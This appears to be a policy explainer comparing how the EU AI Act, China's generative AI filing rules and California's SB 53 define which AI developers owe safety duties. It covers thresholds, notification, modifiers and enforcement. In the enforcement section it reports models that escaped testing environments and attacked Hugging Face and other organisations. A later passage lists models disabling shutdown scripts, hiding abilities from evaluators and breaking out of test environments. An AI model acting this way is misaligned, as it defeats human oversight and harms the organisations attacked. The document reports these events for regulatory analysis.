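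A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Suppose A plans the training run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier, using 25,000 chips for 90 days. Training would pass 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day, but A cannot wait until then. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify it within two weeks of that estimate. A would report its compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated it. If the estimate were below the threshold, A would have to keep monitoring its compute while it developed the model.

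The AI Office can thus learn of a model months before its release, but it relies on the developer to tell it. In November 2026, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

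### Arguing against classification

A provider can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. It should submit test results, or forecast results if training has not finished, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use.

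A provider cannot cite its safeguards to show that its model poses no systemic risk. If a model could assist a serious cyberattack but its developer has trained it to refuse, the Commission still considers the model a systemic risk, though a reduced one. Otherwise, a developer could assert that its safeguards work and so avoid the duty to test them.

The provider must perform the Article 55 duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

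The Commission judges "most advanced" against current models, so the standard rises as models improve. It also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case against being listed in late 2026 than it would have had in March 2023, when GPT-4 became the first publicly known model above the threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 such models from 12 developers by June 2025.

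The Commission can also change the threshold, or add other measures of capability, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* criticises fixed compute thresholds but approves of this flexibility, and points out that California's SB 53 requires only an annual review. The European threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in October 2026. Until the Commission raises it, providers of models that have fallen well behind the most advanced ones must each argue for an exemption, and perform the duties in the meantime.

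### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces a recital that mentions the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under Annex XIII, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This matters for agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions as well as produce text, because a model that controls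 many tools could qualify even if its training compute were unremarkable.

A provider designated in this way owes the Article 55 duties from the moment it learns of the decision. If a provider failed to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the provider for that failure. The duties then date back to when the model first had high-impact capabilities, so a provider can't delay them by staying silent if the Commission eventually finds out.

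The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider whose model has been designated under Annex XIII to wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and to give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### The list of models with systemic risk

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The article sets no deadline and does not specify what an entry must contain. The Commission does not appear to have published a list by early December 2026, 16 months after Article 52 began to apply. The notifications it receives should give it most of the information it needs for the list.

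A missing list has little effect on providers, because their duties begin when a model meets the test or the Commission designates it. By contrast, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the heaviest duties follow from a decision naming the platform.

Other companies need the list more. A firm that builds on an open-source model cannot be sure whether the model's provider owes it documentation, because the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A firm that modifies a model may also need to know the model's status to tell which compute threshold applies. Epoch AI's count can help with both questions, but it relies on public information and outside estimates and cannot show which providers have successfully contested their classification.

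Even a complete list might be hard to match with products on sale. The European Commission treats all versions a provider develops from the same main training run as one model, even if each has a new name. It chose this rule because nobody has found a good way to decide which changes create a new model. It concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

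*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found a training-data summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not owe a second summary if it developed Sol from Luna, but the researchers could not tell whether it did. Under the same rule, a version released in 2026 may have until August 2027 to comply if the provider developed it from a model that was on the EU market before August 2025. A useful list would therefore show each model's product names and when the model first went on the EU market.

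### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Whether the modification uses more than a third of the original compute is only an indicative test of such a change.

B would have to train A's model on about 13 trillion more tokens to use a third of the model's original training compute. The fine-tuning in the earlier example uses far less, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

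This comparison assumes that B knows how much compute A used, which many developers do not disclose. If B cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a much lower threshold instead.

| What B knows about the original model | Compute that makes B a provider |
|---|---|
| Its training compute was 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | More than 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| It has systemic risk, but its compute is unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
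| It is general-purpose without systemic risk, and its compute is unknown | More than about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Under the second threshold, B's 5 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to make it a provider. So the same modification may or may not create duties, depending on what B can find out. The lower threshold is cautious because it is set as if a model whose training compute is unknown had only just reached 10^25 FLOP. It also gives B a strong reason to ask A for the number, or to look for a credible public estimate, before it starts training.

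If B becomes a provider in this way, it must notify the Commission, because it has heavily modified a model with high-impact capabilities. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier's duties cover only the modification, and the one-third test never applies to the original developer. This limit works well for documentation, because B can describe its own training data and leave the rest to A. It works less well for risk assessment, since dangerous behaviour may come from A's training and B's changes together. But unlike under the Korean draft notice, A must assess the base model in any case, because that model is far above the European threshold.

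A gap remains when the original model is just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the original model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B adds 2 × 10^24, the result is above the threshold, but B has used less than a third of the original compute. Under the Commission's one-third test, neither company would owe the Article 55 duties unless the Commission designated the model. Compute is also a poor guide to some modifications, since a company could use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could still treat such a company as a provider, but the company would have little warning. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and may change its approach as companies use more compute to modify models.

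### Small and open-source providers

The indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. One objection is that the lower tier makes small companies and volunteers document models that pose no serious danger.

The Commission and the legislators have partly answered it. After consulting the public, the European Commission changed the threshold it had first proposed. It had found that its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Act itself exempts many open-source providers from keeping technical documentation for authorities, supplying documentation to other companies and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must:

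- release the model under a licence that lets others use, change and distribute it, without charging for it;
- publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it;
- have a model without systemic risk.

Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because people who examine the published parameters cannot tell what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright. These are also the duties that matter most to authors and publishers, who have no contract with the provider.

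The exemption does not cover a small company that keeps its model closed or charges for it. Such a company owes the same four documentation duties as Google and faces the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. The European Commission says that small and medium-sized companies receive special consideration when authorities set penalties.

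Some evidence suggests that size is not the main obstacle to compliance. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that in March 2026 an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. This is one official's impression, and the small companies that came forward may have been the best prepared. The objection is in any case weaker against Article 53 than against Article 55, because most of the risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties that the Center for Data Innovation complains are a "compliance tax" on harmless models belong to the second tier.

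### The Code of Practice

Article 55 lists the tasks that a provider must perform but gives little detail on how to perform them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and other interested groups, supplies the methods. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the code, because the Commission has assessed it as adequate. A provider that doesn't follow it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

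The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Under this third chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how the company tests its models, which levels of risk it accepts, what safeguards it adds at each level and who is responsible. The signatory also writes a Model Report for each model, applying the framework to it. The duty therefore covers both the company's general practice and the individual model, as in California.

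Responsibility inside the company is the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A framework must assign four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages risk;
- managing the risks themselves;
- supporting and monitoring that work;
- providing assurance that it is adequate.

The company must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study interprets these requirements partly by comparison with other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. It focuses on the division into four responsibilities because it found the greatest need for clarification there.

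The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Reports in full, but signatories publish only summaries of them, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a provider to publish a risk-management framework. A European reader may therefore learn more about a developer's precautions from the framework California requires it to publish than from anything EU law requires it to publish.

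The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas Article 55 only requires a report "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The European Commission counts it as a serious breach if someone steals a model's parameters or the model copies them out itself.

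Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still owes every duty that applies to its models, because signing the Code is only one way to show compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

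The Commission can now demand information from providers, test their models and order them to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or make the provider withdraw or recall it. Before issuing such an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can fine providers that give misleading answers or refuse access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

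The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He concludes that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as posing systemic risk. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that had not yet been in informal contact with the office. The requests partly make up for the weakness of self-declaration, because a company that has never come forward must now answer questions.

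Since the end of July, companies that build on a model have also been able to report its provider to the office for breaching Articles 53 to 55, through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work for providers can send the office information through a separate whistleblower tool, introduced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

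The AI Office has a small staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI argued that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The two tiers make this easier, but many smaller providers still owe documentation that the office may rarely have time to check.

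The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and later asked for more. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

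On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the duties apply before a model's release. The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Legal experts have questioned whether the Commission has authority over these incidents, because both happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count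 as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption for scientific research is a weak defence for a company that develops models to sell. The exclusion of models before release is a stronger defence, but the Act requires notification before training has finished, and the European Commission expects providers to manage risks from the start of the main training run. The Commission's broad definition of a model may also help its case. If an escaped model came from the same training run as one already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that the two are versions of a single model, that the provider had placed that model on the market, and that the provider owed the duties for every version.

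That argument would fail for an entirely new model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when the use is essential to a product or service sold in the EU or affects the rights of people there. The EU rules would therefore cover a bank that assessed loan applicants with its own general-purpose model, while South Korea's rules are less certain to do so. The EU rules might not cover a laboratory that used a new model only to speed up its own research, even if the model were more dangerous than anything the laboratory sold.

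## China's filing duty for providers of public generative AI services

The Chinese central government's main rule on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has applied since 15 August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. It has no threshold for training compute, revenue or number of users, so a start-up offering a single chatbot falls under the same rules as Alibaba.

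The Measures require anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China to use training data from lawful sources, stop illegal content and report it to the authorities, handle complaints, and explain the training data to inspectors. Article 17 adds a safety-assurance duty for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. As written, Article 17 covers only some providers, but it goes further than the EU's documentation duties for all general-purpose models because the provider has to let officials test its AI.

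### Who has to file

The Interim Measures define neither "public opinion properties" nor "the public". A narrow reading of "public opinion properties" would cover only services that let users spread opinions to each other, while a broad one would cover almost any chatbot that can discuss current affairs. Officials seem to prefer the broad reading, since the services that have filed include assistants that run on a phone, which give users little means of sharing opinions with each other.

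In the running example, company A has to file because it offers its model to the public as a chatbot. Law firm D does not have to file because it uses the assistant only in its own work. Company B, which built the assistant, could argue that law firms are not "the public" and that a tool for drafting contracts has no capacity for social mobilisation. Both arguments are plausible, and the Measures do not resolve them.

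A cannot avoid the Measures by letting other companies build the products, because the Measures count access through a programming interface as providing a service. Older rules on synthetic text, images and sound may also apply. According to *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), those rules require both the service provider and the company supplying the technology to file their algorithms if they meet the same public-opinion test.

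### How a provider files

The Guangzhou city government's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration* describes two separate filings. The algorithm filing is an online form, due within ten working days of starting the service. The large-model filing is much more demanding:

1. The company notifies the internet office of its province and obtains the filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and prepares test accounts.
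3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
4. The provincial office sends a successful application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment.
5. The CAC issues a filing number, or the company has to start over.

The filing documents include a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also supply test accounts both with and without its additional content controls. Officials can therefore compare what the model produces with what reaches the user, which partly avoids the choice between regulating models and regulating systems.

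Filing is closer to a licence than to a notification, because a company can fail at two levels of review. The Guangzhou guide gives no time limit for either review, so a company that knows what to prepare still cannot find out when it will be able to launch.

For a provider that fails to file, the Interim Measures refer to the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and set no fine of their own. Where those laws don't cover the breach, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the breach. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the breach or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which would presumably include blocking.

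The authorities do act against AI products on a large scale. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, though that figure does not show how many had failed to file.

### What the tests measure

The assessment is currently based on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It appears in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as recommended, but its introduction lists filing and registration as one of its uses. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, along with universities and state bodies.

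The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. Another five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. An appendix sets out how to test for them:

| Item | Minimum size | Sample for the test | Result needed |
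|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to draw out harmful content | 2,000 questions, updated monthly | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable in the human check, 98% in the software check |

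The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for filtering.

The requirement in the third row of the table keeps developers from passing the second by making a model refuse every question about politics. The questions the model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so it has to discuss these subjects without producing prohibited content.

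The 90 per cent requirement applies to the model's unfiltered output. It is an average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for each. The question bank needs only 50 questions on inciting subversion, for example, and 20 on invading privacy. If a risk has 50 questions out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. Since a model can give 100 bad answers and still pass, it could fail every question on that risk and on three others of the same size. Such a pass rate suits a regulator that wants to reduce bad content, but it would be a poor test for a danger where one answer could do great harm.

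The standard's other requirements concern the service. Providers must monitor what users enter, employ staff to monitor the quality of answers, accept complaints and regularly check the model for backdoors. They must also conduct a new in-house assessment after an important update. CSET, which published the translation, questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

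### Registration for services built on a filed model

A company that directly uses an already filed model can usually follow a shorter procedure called registration. Local internet offices handle it, and successful applicants receive an "online number" instead of a filing number. Under the Guangzhou guide, these applicants don't have to submit a safety assessment report, but they must still provide keywords, test questions and test accounts.

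If B's assistant needs clearance at all, B can therefore rely on A's filing for most of the work on the model. Companies in South Korea have been asking for this division of labour. The parts B adds could still cause harm, as in the AlienChat case, but the test accounts let the local office try out the finished assistant.

If B fine-tunes A's model and runs the result itself, it is no longer clear that B is "directly" using a filed model, and China has no compute threshold, like the EU's one-third test, for how much change is allowed. B cannot use the shorter procedure if it builds on a model that nobody has filed, such as an American model unavailable in China. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, written for foreign companies, therefore explains how to design an application around a filed model. AppInChina sells services in this market, and its guide describes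 registration only as the "likely" requirement.

### The public lists

The CAC publishes and regularly updates a national list of filed services. Its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* reports that 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026 and that local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Over the next ten months, filings grew by two-thirds and registrations more than doubled.

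Local offices also announce their own additions. Shanghai had 207 filed services by 23 September, according to Yicai's *Shanghai Adds Two Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

A model's name, the organisation that filed it, the date and the filing number are enough to identify a filing. Peking University's *Registration Form for Large-Model Projects on Campus* (2026) collects these details when a project fine-tunes somebody else's model. Products already on the market must display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use, in a prominent place or on the details page. Customers can therefore trace an unfamiliar chatbot to a model and look up who filed that model. The EU has no comparable link between its planned list and the products on sale.

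A filing number removes most of a company's doubt about whether it may offer its service, but it does not help a company that is still deciding whether it needs one. If B finds no similar contract tools on the list, it faces the problem of "null compliance" again, because it cannot tell whether such tools are exempt or in breach.

The CAC faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months, far more than all filings and registrations since 2023. Many of these companies may have no public service, or no product at all, so the CAC cannot tell from the gap how many are evading the filing duty.

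A customer can infer from a filing number that a model passed, but not how well. Providers submit the safety assessment report to the authorities, and neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires them to publish it. For the separate algorithm filing, companies must publish a description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The standard also requires providers to tell users about the service's limitations. Neither disclosure amounts to a risk-management framework like the one California requires.

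Customers may also learn little from the list about the version they are using. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026. Chinese companies probably updated far more than one model in that time, and the standard leaves it to the provider to reassess a model after an update.

### Research, internal use and catastrophic risk

Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size for its own research without filing. This exclusion is explicit, whereas it is unclear whether the South Korean and EU rules cover such a laboratory. A Chinese company that offers its service only abroad is also outside the Measures. The Measures do not mention developers that publish a model's parameters for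 others to download, although Chinese companies release many of the leading models this way.

The exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to control what the public reads. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang say the Measures target the risks of public-facing services, particularly the safety and security of their content. The 31 risks in the standard fit that description. None specifically concerns helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or a model escaping its developer's control. Some dangerous answers would fall under broad headings such as endangering national security or another person's health, but a provider can build a complete question bank without asking about pathogens. The tests also assess a model's responses to questions, so they would reveal little about an AI agent that behaves well in conversation and then breaks into a server.

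### Attention to frontier risk in 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials have since paid much more attention to these dangers. TC260, the committee responsible for the national standard, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. It warns that AI may improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. It also describes behaviours such as models disabling shutdown scripts, hiding their abilities from evaluators, or breaking out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

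The framework would also change how the level of care a system needs is decided. It grades risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It includes separate safety guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users. A duty based on this scheme could apply to developers before any public launch.

The framework creates no such duty for now. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained in the television interview *News 1+1: AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) that it is guidance, though regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them. A provider that ignored the framework's advice on loss of control could still obtain a filing number if it passed the content tests.

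The binding changes have been narrower. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in late 2025. Rules on human-like AI companions came into force in July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These rules add duties for a particular use, much as South Korea does for high-impact AI, and do not depend on how capable the model is.

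The CAC proposed a broader change on 3 July 2026, when it published a draft revision of the general regulation on internet services. Yicai's *CAC Again Seeks Comments on Revised Internet Information Services Rules* (2026) describes a new section on AI in the draft, with provisions on responding to "larger" AI safety risks. But the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the draft still requires a security assessment for services with public-opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation. If the final text keeps that trigger and adds no other, a powerful model without public users will still not need an assessment.

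In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for models, but the stated concerns were data leaks and false answers. That month, China's main planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Such a law could extend safety duties to developers that offer nothing to the public, and several groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts.

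## California's move from covered models to large developers

California's lawmakers have based developers' duties on the training run, whereas China's filing duty begins when a company offers a service to the public. Their first bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models above a compute and cost threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold but reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law took effect in January 2026. In December 2026, legislators introduced two bills that would change the definitions again.

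### Covered models in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, whatever the size of the developer. According to an analysis of SB 53 by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training such a "covered model" a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against cyberattacks and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If the model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the model's compute cost for a first offence, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, and 30 per cent for repeat offences.

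The cost condition would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at 50 per cent of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the chip time alone would cost $112 million. At $1.50, it would cost $84 million, and a developer with few other training costs could build the same model without having any duties under the bill. The bill would have let a new Board of Frontier Models correct for this by updating the scope through regulation.

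According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the bill also required the developer to consider harm that a "covered model derivative" might cause, as well as harm from the model itself. Derivatives were modified copies, including fine-tuned ones, so if company A had trained a covered model and company B had fine-tuned it, A's duties would have extended to B's version.

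This would have avoided some of the gaps that modifiers create under other laws, but Company A can't foresee everything other companies will do with its model, and it loses control of any copy they download. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

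### The governor's objections

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill's scope was both too narrow and too broad. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

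The first complaint supports a lower compute threshold, or tests of what a model can do. The second supports rules based on use, like South Korea's rules on high-impact AI. The second complaint is weaker because SB 1047 mainly concerned harms that a model's capabilities make possible. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can do so even if most customers use it to summarise emails.

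Neither complaint supports a revenue threshold. That idea came later and had a different purpose, which was to spare start-ups the cost of compliance.

### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the quantity it measures. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then amended SB 53 to follow the report. On 9 July 2025, his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the bill as a requirement for "the largest AI companies".

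At that point the bill defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of company size. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The legislature narrowed the bill further before passing it in September.

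| | As the committee amended it in July 2025 | As passed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Duties for developers with less revenue | None | A short report on each model, and incident reports |
| Models the duties cover | All of a large developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
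| Who can change the definition | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The higher revenue threshold did not help every smaller company. A developer with $300 million in revenue now has only the basic duties instead of the full set, but a developer with $50 million, which would have had no duties under the July version, now has to publish reports and disclose incidents.

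The change in which models are covered has attracted less attention than the revenue threshold, but it may matter more. Under the July version, a company with sufficient revenue was covered if it had one very large model. It then had to publish a safety protocol for all its foundation models, or explain why it had left some out as posing no material catastrophic risk. This partly met Newsom's first complaint because it covered smaller models at large companies. The final law drops this requirement, so a large company can now train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, find it more dangerous than its older and larger models, and leave it out of the published framework.

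The Attorney General could not have used his power over the definition to cover poorly funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, without a new law. If he found that such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal. Removing the power therefore did little to limit the legislature's ability to regulate small laboratories, but it eliminated a quick way to correct the compute and revenue thresholds for companies at the frontier.

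### What each tier owes

The final law's definitions build on one another. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model above the compute threshold. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, exceeded the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year.

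| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Publish a risk framework for its frontier models, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from its own internal use of frontier models | No | Yes |
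| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company | No | Yes |

Summaries of the law differ on the second row. FPF says every frontier developer must publish the risk summaries, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says only large developers must. The committee's version is more reliable because it separates the two sets of requirements item by item.

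The basic report required of smaller frontier developers gives the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of this requires the company to find out whether the model is dangerous. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue must report an accident and must not lie about its model's risks, but only large developers have a safety-assurance duty in the full sense.

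Even for large developers, the state sets no safety standard. A framework must describe how the company defines dangerous levels of capability, assesses its models against those levels, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. The company chooses the levels and safeguards, and the law requires it to follow its framework. A detailed framework is therefore more useful to readers but riskier for the company, because specific commitments are easier to break. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

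Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from the state's public-records law. The public can therefore read about a company's methods and its results for released models, but learns much less about models it has not released.

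### A company that grows past the revenue threshold

Suppose company A earns $400 million in 2026. In March 2027 it releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Only its 2026 revenue counts, so A is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it publishes the basic report. A then earns $650 million in 2027.

Company A's revenue for 2027 passes $500 million that autumn, but its duties don't change until 1 January 2028, because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year. A then has to publish a framework and start sending the state summaries of its internal risks. In practice, it should write the framework before January, while it is still estimating its revenue for the year. If a company finishes the year at about $500 million, whether these duties apply may depend on accounts it has not yet closed.

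The framework must apply to A's frontier models, including the one from March. But a developer must publish risk summaries only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If A leaves the March model largely unchanged, it can keep selling the model for years without publishing any assessment of it. A also has some control over when the duty to publish arises, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial.

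Developers can also lose this status. If A's revenue falls to $450 million in 2028, A stops being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, even though its model is as capable as before. A remains a frontier developer because the definition includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model.

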